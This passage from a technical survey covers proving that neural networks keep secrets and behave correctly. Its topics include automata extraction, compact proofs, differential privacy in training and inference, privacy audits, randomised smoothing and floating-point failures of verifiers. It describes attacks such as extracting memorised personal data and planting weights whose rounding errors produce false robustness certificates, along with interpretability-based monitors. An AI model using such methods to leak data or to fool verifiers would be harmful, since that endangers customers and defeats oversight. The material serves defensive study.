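On networks trained to imitate random 10-state automata, the extracted automata agreed with the network on at least 99.8% of random strings on average, even at a length of 1,000 symbols. The method was also good at exposing networks that only seemed to have learned their task. One network, trained to recognise valid e-mail addresses, correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings. The search soon found that it accepted `5x.nem`, which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexamples in 400 seconds. But the search didn't find a usable stand-in for this network. After about three minutes it produced a 134-state automaton that classified the training strings hardly better than chance.

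For the bank, extraction is therefore a stronger kind of attack test. Every counterexample is a real input on which the network and the proposed automaton differ, but if the search finds none, $d$ remains unknown.

### From transformers to automata and programs

Transformers are harder to convert because they process all their tokens together and have no state that they update symbol by symbol. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, trained a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and then extracted an automaton from that network. They tried this on 16 simple languages, such as the binary numbers divisible by 4. The automaton matched the transformer on every string in the data for eight of the languages, and on 95% to 99.6% for another four. For the remaining four, which the transformer had barely learned, it matched on 69% to 76%, where guessing would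 give about 50%. Each data set had roughly a thousand random strings, so even an automaton that matched on all of them could disagree with the transformer on about 0.3% of such strings.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, instead translate small transformers into programs in RASP, a family of programming languages whose basic operations mirror those of a transformer. They prove that an exact translation exists if the transformer's layer normalisation can be replaced by a linear operation without changing the outputs. This program has $d=0$, but it is no easier to analyse than the network. It has a variable for every path that information can take through the layers, so its size grows exponentially with the size of the network.

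Huang and colleagues therefore prune the program, removing every part that barely affects the output. If the network also works on inputs longer than those it was trained on, this often leaves a program that a person can read, such as one that counts brackets. They accept a pruned program as faithful if it makes the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of inputs. This threshold is sensible for finding out which algorithm the network uses, but it allows the program to disagree with the network on one input in ten. The test also compares only the most probable token at each position, so two distributions that give that token probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 would count as a match, although they are at least 0.48 apart.

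### Proofs built from an understanding of the mechanism

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's weights to describe the algorithm it uses to compute its answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such descriptions to prove how often a network is right. They trained 151 transformers, from different random starting points, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has a single attention layer and about 8,300 weights.

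The network's attention to a number grows exponentially with the number's size, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention. The network then copies whatever it attends to.

Each input is four numbers with 64 possible values each, so there are about 16.8 million inputs, and running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy. Shorter proofs rely on how the network finds the maximum. Attention takes a weighted average, so if the network finds the maximum whenever the smaller numbers are all equal, it also finds it when they differ. A proof can therefore check only combinations of three numbers: the largest, the last and one other.

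Still shorter proofs check only pairs. They have to bound parts of the calculation separately and then add up the worst cases, even when those can't occur together. Interval bounds have the same weakness. Gross and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by separating each part into an average, which they could track exactly, and a small remainder. The table gives averages over the 151 networks:

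| What the proof checks | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Pairs, with averages separated out | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Pairs, without this step | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The three-number proof needs about four million times less computation than checking every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The mathematical part of each proof holds for any weights in a network of this design, so retraining requires repeating only the computation.

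These theorems bound average accuracy over uniformly random inputs, which is the wrong quantity for secrecy. The network's true accuracy is 99.92%, but it is still wrong on about 13,000 inputs, and an attacker may need only one. However, the three-number proof derives its bound by certifying individual inputs. If the surrounding software refused all uncertified inputs, the network would match the function "output the largest number" exactly on the rest, with $d=0$. The refusals would have to depend only on public numbers, or they would leak information too.

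An exact stand-in can also show that a system is insecure. If one of the four numbers is secret and the attacker chooses the other three, the attacker can set those three to 0 to make the function output the secret. This analysis takes one line and doesn't involve the weights.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later papers that use compact proofs, one by Wu and colleagues and one by Jaburi and colleagues. It treats the method mainly as a way to grade explanations. A more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound from a shorter proof.

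The main obstacle to extending this approach to larger networks is the part of the computation that nobody can explain. Gross and colleagues ran into it even in a network with one layer, whereas large language models have dozens. They approximated a product of several matrices by keeping one dominant pattern, and the error was small. When they approximated each matrix separately, each error was also small, but the proof had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the accuracy guarantee became trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't add up in practice.

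### How much of a large model anyone can explain

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating a network's internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic bases monitors on it, though the team does not yet consider these monitors reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

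Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more optimistic. He argues that most neurons in large language models represent one central concept, and estimates from preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B that this is true of roughly 90% of the units examined. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected reactions in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work an important update but doubts that interpretability will soon be solved.

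Neither kind of progress is enough for a secrecy proof. A monitor can catch a leak without bounding the leaks it misses. Knowing a neuron's main function helps explain why a model misbehaved, but many of Cammarata's neurons also have small related uses, and a proof has to account for those and for the units with no clear function. If it can't, it must assume the worst case for them, as Gross and colleagues did with their unexplained errors. For the bank's assistant, no published explanation comes close to giving a $d$ that holds for every message.

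### Grading what the attacker knows

One could also leave the network unchanged and make the symbolic model less rigid. A Dolev–Yao attacker either has a term or doesn't, so the model can't represent a hundred observations that each reveal a little. *Graded Symbolic Verification with a Fuzzy Dolev-Yao Attacker Model* (Moran, 2026) gives the attacker a grade between 0 and 1 for each term. A derived term gets the lowest grade among the terms used to derive it, so a ciphertext of grade 1 and a key of grade 0.4 yield a plaintext of grade 0.4. Side-channel observations, such as measurements of timing or power use, update grades by multiplication, and a secret counts as lost when its grade reaches a threshold.

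Taken literally, the last two rules conflict, because multiplying a grade by a number no greater than 1 cannot raise it to the threshold. Moran's program instead grades the candidate values of a secret, lowers the grades of unlikely candidates after each observation, and lets the attacker use the secret once few enough plausible candidates remain.

Moran applied this to the Needham–Schroeder protocol with Lowe's repair. Without leaks, a model checker explored 127,742 states and found no authentication failure. With leaks, one coarse and one fine observation were enough for the attacker to forge Alice's last message to Bob. A protocol that passes the usual symbolic check can therefore fail when small leaks accumulate.

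The model still assumes that the cryptography is perfect apart from the leaks. It covers only a bounded number of sessions and doesn't cover properties that compare two runs. Experts choose the threshold and the size of each leak, so the verdict depends on their estimates. Grades aren't probabilities, so a grade below the threshold doesn't bound an attacker's advantage.

Moran doesn't model neural networks. To apply the method to the bank's assistant, a modeller would have to enter how far each reply can narrow down the PIN. Proving that figure correct would require a bound on the network's behaviour for every message.

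## Guarantees from added random noise

Without analysing the network, the bank can bound what any possible reply reveals. It limits how much one secret can influence the result, then adds enough random noise to hide the remaining influence. This works best for the old customer messages, which affect the assistant only through its weights.

### Hiding one customer in a count

Suppose the bank publishes how many customers wrote to it about fraud. The count is 812 with Alice and 811 without her, so someone who knows which other customers wrote can tell whether she did. The bank can instead publish the count plus a random number $z$, drawn with a density proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon|z|}$. Removing Alice shifts the distribution of the published number by 1, which changes its density at any point by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, this factor is about 1.1, and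 the published count is typically off by about 10.

The proof uses only the fact that one customer changes the count by at most 1, so it holds whatever the attacker knows about everyone else. A training algorithm can similarly limit each record's effect, so nobody has to prove such a limit from the finished weights.

Differential privacy is the general form of this guarantee. Call two data sets neighbours if they differ in one record. A randomised algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

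$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

for all neighbours $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of outputs. If both parameters are 0, the definition requires identical distributions, as noninterference does. The $\delta$ term allows for rare failures, and they can be severe. De Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*, point out that an algorithm could publish the whole database with probability $\delta$ and still satisfy the definition. So $\delta$ has to be tiny.

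Later processing can't weaken the guarantee. Let $g$ be any function that doesn't use the private data again, let $T$ be a set of its outputs, and let $S$ be the set of all $y$ with $g(y)\in T$. Then

$$\Pr[g(M(D))\in T]=\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta=e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[g(M(D'))\in T]+\delta.$$

If $g$ makes random choices, the inequality holds for each outcome of those choices and therefore on average.

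For the bank, $M$ is the training run and $g$ is everything done with the weights afterwards, including every reply to every customer and an attacker's study of a stolen copy. A million replies reveal no more about the old messages than the weights do, so the bank doesn't need to limit the number of replies. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) treats it as a mismatch that the bank adds enough noise to protect against attackers who hold the weights, even if real attackers see only replies.

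### What ε = 2 allows

Suppose $\delta$ is negligible and an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the bank trained on a particular record. By Bayes' rule, whatever the attacker observes multiplies the odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon=2$, odds of 1 to 1 become at most 7.39 to 1, which is a probability of $7.39/8.39$, or 88%. An attacker who started at 1% could reach at most 7%.

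Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove a corresponding limit of $\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$ on the attacker's advantage and show that some algorithms reach it. For $\varepsilon=2$ the limit is 0.76. Cryptographers would reject a cipher that gave an attacker that much advantage, but a particular training run may leak far less than the limit allows.

The guarantee weakens quickly if a secret appears in several records. Removing it from five records takes five steps between neighbouring datasets, and each step can multiply the attacker's odds by $e^2$, so the bound becomes $\varepsilon=10$. The attacker's belief can then rise from 50% to 99.995%, which leaves almost no protection. This calculation bounds the attacker's advantage at 0.9999. The exact formula that Che and colleagues derive gives a slightly lower 0.996 for five copies, but the difference is too small to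 help the bank.

Guessing a whole secret is harder than detecting a record, so even $\varepsilon=10$ can protect a long random key. If $\delta=0$, the chance of guessing a secret in one record grows by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. For a random four-digit PIN, $\varepsilon=2$ therefore allows a chance of at most 7.4 in 10,000. If the PIN is in five records, the factor rises to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. For a random 128-bit API key in five records, the same factor keeps the chance below $10^{-34}$. If $\delta$ is positive, the bound for this key is roughly $3{,}400\delta$.

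### Private gradient descent

Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced the standard method for training networks this way in 2016, the same year as the experiment with Alice, Bob and Eve. The adjustments that ordinary training makes to the weights come from a list of numbers called the gradient. Private gradient descent, usually called DP-SGD, changes each step:

1. Sample a batch by including every record independently with the same small probability. This is Poisson sampling.
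2. Compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for each record in the batch, and clip it by scaling it down to length $C$ if it is longer.
3. Add the clipped gradients together, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate.
4. Update the weights and add the privacy loss of this step to the running total.

With an expected batch size of $B$, the noisy gradient is

$$\tilde g=\frac1B\left(\sum_{i\in\text{batch}} g_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\sigma C\,\mathcal N(0,I)\right).$$

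Removing a record changes the sum by a vector of length at most $C$, whatever the network computes. The proof uses no other fact about the network, so it is the same for networks of any size. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) note in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* that any optimiser can then turn the noisy gradient into an update without weakening the guarantee, because this step is post-processing.

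The simplest way to account for the total is to add up the $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ of all steps, but this overstates the loss over a long run. Most accountants track a finer measure and convert it at the end. One such measure is Rényi divergence, which compares two distributions through an average of powers of their probability ratio. Sato (2026), in *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)*, gives the rules. If a record takes part in a step, the step costs $\alpha/(2\sigma^2)$, where $\alpha>1$ is a number the analyst can choose. Costs add, and a total cost of $\rho$ gives

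$$\varepsilon=\rho+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha-1}.$$

Random sampling lowers the cost much further, because the attacker doesn't know which steps used the record.

### VaultGemma and what has followed it

Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, in September 2025. Its developers trained it from scratch with DP-SGD on the 13 trillion tokens they had used for an ordinary model, Gemma 2. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a differential privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon\le2$ and $\delta\le1.1\times10^{-10}$, where one record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

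The guarantee for this training run relies heavily on random sampling. The run had 100,000 steps, batches of about 518,000 sequences and $\sigma=0.614$. Its thirteen trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, so each sequence entered roughly four batches. If every sequence had been used in every step, Sato's rules would give an $\varepsilon$ of about 136,000. If the attacker knew which four steps had used a sequence, $\varepsilon$ would be about 27. Choosing the batches at random lowers $\varepsilon$ to 2.

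The noise cost a lot of quality, as these percentages of correct answers show:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

*VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) compares the result of private training to ordinary models from about five years earlier. It explains that private training works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than usual, so scaling up takes a lot of computing power. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) models this trade-off between computing power, privacy and quality.

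No privately pretrained language model larger than VaultGemma appears to have been released by late 2026. In June of that year, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) still presented VaultGemma as its example of private training at production scale. In September, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) still used VaultGemma to study private pretraining, and found that it made more false statements than the ordinary Gemma models.

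*JAX-Privacy* (2026) reports that Google has privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, on recent Wikipedia articles, protecting sequences of 512 tokens. When the model wrote about AI topics from those articles, 32.9% of its claims were correct before fine-tuning, 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% after private fine-tuning with $\varepsilon=16$, and 31.6% with $\varepsilon=8$. At $\varepsilon=8$ the model had apparently learned nothing useful about these topics.

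Narrow tasks can tolerate the noise better. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes a model that corrects and predicts typing on Google's phone keyboard. In a live test, it matched the production model on the main usability measures while using a third of the privacy budget.

### One record is not one person

A guarantee for each sequence doesn't protect a customer who wrote forty messages. Sinha and McKenna say that if many sequences contain information about a fact, VaultGemma can generally state that fact. They recommend protecting users instead of sequences when it is clear whose data is whose. The bank could do this by treating all of a customer's messages as one record and clipping their combined gradient. But a message from Alice's husband about her debts would still be part of his record, not hers.

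Copies of a document cause the same problem. VaultGemma's training data could contain up to seven copies of a document, and each copy of a sequence counts as a separate record under the guarantee. A secret that occurs once in such a document therefore has a bound of up to $\varepsilon=14$.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested how repeating a secret in the training data affects whether a model reveals it. They put 800 e-mail addresses and phone numbers into fine-tuning data, each between 1 and 50 times, and trained four small models. Then they gave each model the text before a secret and checked whether it completed the secret. After ordinary training, LLaMA-3.2-1B completed 16% of the secrets that had occurred 5 times and 95% of those that had occurred 20 times. With clipping alone, it took more copies for LLaMA to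 complete the secrets, but it still completed every secret that had occurred 50 times. With both clipping and noise, at $\varepsilon=5$, none of the 9,600 attempts across all models and training runs succeeded.

For a secret with 50 copies, the formal bound is $\varepsilon=250$, which guarantees nothing. The only evidence that those secrets are safe is therefore that the attacks failed, and Noor and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks might succeed. The models also became much less useful. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, LLaMA's accuracy fell from 79% to 47%. Noor and colleagues also fine-tuned VaultGemma, whose accuracy fell from 54% to 32%, about what guessing among three answers would give.

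Private fine-tuning also leaves the earlier training data unprotected. If the bank starts from an ordinary general-purpose model, that model may already have memorised people's details from the web, and fine-tuning won't erase them. If some of the bank's messages leaked onto the web before the model's developer collected its data, the bank's guarantee won't cover those copies either.

### Audits that refute a guarantee

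An auditor can test a claimed $\varepsilon$ by running the training many times, with and without a chosen record, and trying to tell the results apart. Suppose the attack correctly detects the record in a fraction $t$ of the runs that used it, and reports it in a fraction $f$ of those that didn't. Differential privacy requires

$$t\le e^{\varepsilon}f+\delta.$$

If $t=0.5$, $f=0.01$ and $\delta$ is negligible, then $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\ln 50\approx3.9$, so a claim that $\varepsilon=2$ is false. Real audits allow for sampling error in both $t$ and $f$. Like any test based on attacks, an audit can refute the claim but can't confirm it.

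Audits have shown that the sampling scheme affects how much information leaks. Poisson sampling is slow on large data sets, so developers often shuffle the records and cut the list into equal batches, but report the $\varepsilon$ for Poisson sampling. Shuffling leaks more information because each record appears exactly once in every pass, so an attacker who can rule out all batches but one knows which batch contains the record. With Poisson sampling, the record might not be in any batch.

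Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, found leakage up to four times the claimed $\varepsilon$. For one small image classifier with a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 1, they measured at least 3.46 with batches of 100. With batches of 1,000 they measured 0.96, which doesn't contradict the claim. Two careless variants of shuffling leaked up to ten times the claimed amount. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, proved that such gaps exist and developed a faster way to do Poisson sampling, which VaultGemma's developers adapted. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) says that shuffling is still preferred in many large-scale implementations.

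Programming errors can be worse. DP-SGD clips each gradient and then divides the sum by the batch size. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) describes a published scheme that accidentally divided first. The difference is easy to miss:

$$\frac1B\sum_i\mathrm{clip}_C(g_i)\qquad\text{became}\qquad\sum_i\mathrm{clip}_C\!\left(\frac{g_i}{B}\right).$$

One record can change the left-hand side by at most $C/B$, but it can change the right-hand side by up to $C$. With batches of 1,000, a record's influence can be 1,000 times larger than the noise was meant to hide. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) describes a scheme that seemed to outperform the best existing methods by a factor of 30. An audit showed that its privacy claim was false because of a common type of bug. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) reports audits of deliberately flawed versions of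 DP-SGD that measured an $\varepsilon$ of more than 35, against a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 1.27.

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that examines a program's internal steps instead of only its output. Like a check for noninterference, the tool finds errors by comparing two runs. It first runs the program on one data set and records the result of every step that adds noise. It then runs the program on a neighbouring data set and substitutes the recorded results. Code that handles only those results should behave identically in both runs, so a difference means that it has used private data. The tool also checks whether the input to each noisy step changed between the runs by more than the program had declared.

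The researchers tried the tool on 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations. In one library, a certain setting reduced the noise to zero. Opacus, a widely used library for DP-SGD, leaked the exact number of training records, which matters mainly for small data sets. The tool found nothing wrong with JAX-Privacy, which VaultGemma's developers used, but it tests libraries on only a limited set of data and can't prove that a library is correct.

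### Machine-checked noise

A proof assistant can rule out some of these errors. De Medeiros and colleagues wrote SampCert, which has more than 12,000 lines of proof in the proof assistant Lean. They prove general rules for combining private algorithms, and they prove that SampCert's programs draw random numbers from exactly the intended distributions, which are whole-number versions of the Laplace and Gaussian. The programs use whole numbers because attackers have exploited the rounding errors of ordinary computer arithmetic to break privacy. Amazon Web Services uses the verified programs in its differential privacy service. The proofs do not cover information leaked by how long a program takes to run, which de Medeiros and colleagues leave to future work.

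SampCert verifies the noise sampler but not a training run. Sato's machine-checked proofs in Isabelle/HOL, another proof assistant, come closer to DP-SGD. They cover Gaussian noise, composition, post-processing and gradient descent with Poisson sampling. But Sato calls the resulting privacy bound for gradient descent a "rough evaluation", and the proofs concern exact real numbers, not the program that trains a network on thousands of chips. To rely on an $\varepsilon$ for a large model, the bank still has to trust the clipping code, the data loader and the privacy accountant.

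### Noise in every answer

Private inference limits how much text in the context can influence each answer. This protects a PIN or a confidential letter that the bank puts into the context after training, which private training does not protect.

One way is for the software to compute the next token's probabilities twice, once with the letter in the context and once with a blank in its place. It then mixes the two sets, giving the first so little weight that each token's mixed probability is within a factor of $e^{a}$ of its probability with the blank. The mixed probabilities for any two letters are therefore within a factor of $e^{2a}$ of each other. Choosing the token at random from the mixed probabilities supplies the noise, and again the proof requires no analysis of the network.

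Each token weakens the guarantee. A reply of $n$ tokens has a total $\varepsilon$ of at most $2an$, so to keep a 500-token reply within $\varepsilon=2$, each token can add only 0.004. More careful accounting with $\delta=10^{-6}$ raises this to about 0.016. Changing the letter can then alter a token's probability by about 1.6% of its value. If the network would almost never produce a certain name without the letter, it will almost never produce it with the letter either. The bank also has to run the network twice. The $\varepsilon$ values of separate answers about the same letter add up, so five answers at $\varepsilon=2$ give a total of 10.

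Researchers are trying to get better answers for the same $\varepsilon$. *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) bounds the influence of chosen tokens in the context. An $\varepsilon$ of 0 hides those tokens completely, and higher values give better text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is one-sixth that of related methods, but someone still has to mark every token that needs protection. *DP-MIND* (2026) adds noise to a long document piece by piece and carries a compact memory from one piece to the next, which extends private inference to contexts of a million tokens.

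*ScoreShield* (2026) adds noise earlier, to the similarity scores that a system uses to choose which documents to retrieve. In one test with Gemma 3 12B, retrieval without noise gave 55% correct answers, against a baseline of 46%, which was apparently the model without retrieval. With noise, accuracy fell below the baseline, to 39% at $\varepsilon=1$ and 40% at $\varepsilon=10$. It returned to 55% only at $\varepsilon=100$, where the formal guarantee gives no meaningful protection.

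### Randomised smoothing

Noise can also stop a small change in the input from changing a decision. Suppose the bank uses a network to read the amounts on photographed cheques, and a fraudster can alter the pixels slightly. With randomised smoothing, the bank adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the photograph, runs the network on each, and accepts the most common answer.

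Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common answer under this noise and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. If the fraudster moves the input by a distance $r$, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by $r$. However the network behaves, the first probability can fall no lower than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma)$ and the second can rise no higher than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. These limits meet at

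$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

so no change smaller than $R$ can alter the decision. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is 0.64.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this kind of guarantee is tight. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their classifier was both correct and certified against changes up to a distance of 0.5 on 49% of images. This small distance allows one colour value of one pixel to change by half the brightness range or, in an image of typical size, every colour value to change by about a third of one brightness level out of 255.

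The bank can't compute $p_A$ exactly. It has to estimate $p_A$ from samples, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies the time this sampling takes as the method's main weakness. If 1,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, the bank can certify a radius of about $2.5\sigma$ with 99.9% confidence. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius increases to only about $3.8\sigma$.

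This proves integrity against small changes, but not against an attacker who can rewrite an entire e-mail. It doesn't prove secrecy either. The answer still reveals the amount on the cheque, as it should, and the certificate, like any proof of local robustness, covers only small changes. Even within the radius, it guarantees only that the most common answer stays the same. In the example with a radius of 0.64, moving the input by 0.5 can lower that answer's share from 90% to 61%, so someone who sees the individual noisy answers can tell the two inputs apart.

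## Checking that the proof applies to the deployed system

A proof about a neural network applies to a mathematical description of it, made up of a formula, a list of weights and a set of inputs. The bank's customers use a program that runs on a particular chip, rounds numbers, loads whatever weights are on the disk and takes a measurable time to reply. Any of these differences can mean that a correct proof doesn't apply to the program, so the bank has to check each one.

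### A balance that survives in the rounding

The bank's first score network computed $y=(x+s)-s$, where $x$ is the amount a shop requests and $s$ is the customer's secret balance. In exact arithmetic the balance cancels. Now suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits, the shop requests $x=0.499$, and a score of at least 0.5 triggers an extra check:

| Balance $s$ | Exact $x+s$ | Rounded $x+s$ | Score | Extra check? |
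|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.499 | No |
| 1 | 1.499 | 1.50 | 0.50 | Yes |

The shop can now tell the two customers apart, although the theorem is still true. Ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits and fails in the same way at $x=0.5-2^{-25}$, or about 0.49999997. A shop that sees the score itself can tell the customers apart without the threshold, because the last digits of $x$ are kept when the balance is 0 and can be lost when it is 1.

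The order of operations also affects the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$, which is 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. Doing the subtraction first gives 1 in both. Software libraries order operations to suit the hardware, and the order can change from one run to the next.

The bank can repair its score by computing in whole pence, where addition and subtraction are exact unless a number grows too large to store. Alternatively, it can keep floating point and have the software refuse amounts within a millionth of 0.5. The rounding error in this network is below $1.2\times10^{-7}$, so this margin prevents rounding from changing the decision, but the full score would still leak.

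### Certificates that rounding has broken

Most published failures concern certificates of local robustness within some distance $\varepsilon$ of an input. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used floating-point error to find counterexamples to the claims of a complete verifier.

Lipschitz-based certification computes a limit $L$ on how fast the winning answer's lead over its rivals can shrink as the input changes, and certifies an input up to distance $\varepsilon$ if the lead is more than $L\varepsilon$. Since $L$ usually overstates the network's sensitivity, the extra margin might be enough to cover rounding errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a formally verified certifier that computes in exact fractions. On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray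 found false certificates only at distances between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$, which are far too small to matter in practice. Murray also searched the test images for false certificates at the distances people normally use and found none.

Murray then altered the weights so that rounding errors grew about a million times larger while the exact-arithmetic certificates stayed the same. The digit classifier's accuracy on test images fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. For 24 of the 9,549 images that the certifier approved, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. Murray refuted 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates for the other two classifiers in the same way. A bank that buys a network and its certificate from the same supplier should therefore ask what arithmetic the certificate covers.

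Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depended on how and where they ran. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11% in 32-bit. The behaviour of others changed with the software library, the processor or the number of images processed together. All eight verifiers they tested missed the planted behaviour in at least two of the four kinds of network, although in one of those two kinds, no computer they tried triggered it.

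Murray's remedy is to compute the same kind of margin used for the bank's score, but for a whole network. The certifier requires the lead to exceed $L\varepsilon$ plus a bound on the rounding error that holds for every input within distance $\varepsilon$. It rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, and reduced accuracy only slightly on most of the networks tested. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is an unverified Python program and handles only simple layered networks.

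Another approach is to verify the network's program code, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that earlier attempts with general software verifiers had mixed results. It also shows that the function $x/(1+|x|)$, which some networks use in place of a ReLU, sometimes decreases as $x$ increases in 32-bit arithmetic, although it never does in exact arithmetic. This alone could invalidate a proof that a larger request never gets a lower score.

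### The 0.0001 rule

The organizers of the annual verification competition have to decide whether a reported violation is real, even though their own computers also round numbers. Earlier competitions accepted violations that missed the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance, so two opposite answers could both count as correct. Suppose a network's highest possible score is 0.49995 and the question is whether it can reach 0.5. One tool correctly proves that it can't. Another submits an input that scores 0.49995, which is close enough to be accepted as a violation.

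Under the stricter 2026 rule, which Ladner and colleagues describe, the submitted input must meet its limits exactly. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime. If the output also meets the conditions exactly, the violation is valid, and any tool that reported a proof is wrong. If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the organisers don't penalise the tool that submitted the input, but they also don't count the violation against other tools' proofs.

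This stops a tolerance from causing a true proof to be judged false, but it also lets a false proof go undetected if every known violation falls within the tolerance. Removing the tolerance wouldn't settle these cases, because the reference run is rounded too, and a score whose exact value is 0.50000001 might be computed as 0.49999999. Using a fixed version of the software makes the verdict repeatable but doesn't make it true on other machines. The bank can instead ask for a stronger proof than it needs, such as one showing that the score stays below 0.499.

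Even tiny errors can matter for secrecy. In the 32-bit version of the bank's example, the two scores differ by only $3\times10^{-8}$, which is thousands of times smaller than the competition's tolerance but still reveals something about the balance.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A reported violation is easy to check by running the network, but a reported proof is harder to check. A proof-producing verifier therefore also writes a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

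Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added certificates to the verifier Marabou. Their running example is a tiny network,

$$f_1=\max(0,b_1),\quad b_1=x_1-x_2,\qquad y=\max(0,b_2),\quad b_2=-2f_1,$$

with $x_1$ between 2 and 3 and $x_2$ between $-1$ and 1. The question is whether $y$ can be between 0.25 and 0.5. The certificate is a tree that splits on whether each ReLU is active, and every branch must end in a contradiction:

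- If the first ReLU is inactive, then $b_1\le0$. But $b_1=x_1-x_2$ is at least $2-1=1$.
- If the first is active and the second is not, then $y=0$, which is below 0.25.
- If both are active, then $b_2\ge0$. But the equations combine to give $b_2=-2x_1+2x_2$, which is at most $-4+2=-2$.

For the last branch, the certificate stores the numbers $(-2,1,0,-2,0)$. The checker multiplies each of the five equations by the corresponding number and adds the results. Farkas's lemma guarantees that such numbers exist whenever a set of linear equations and bounds has no solution. Checking them takes only multiplication and addition, even though finding them may take a long search.

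On the collision-avoidance networks, producing certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average. But *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a certificate's size depends on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. Rounding can also introduce errors into the numbers stored in a certificate. According to *PICID* (2025), Marabou checks each set of numbers before storing it and sends failing cases to a more numerically stable solver.

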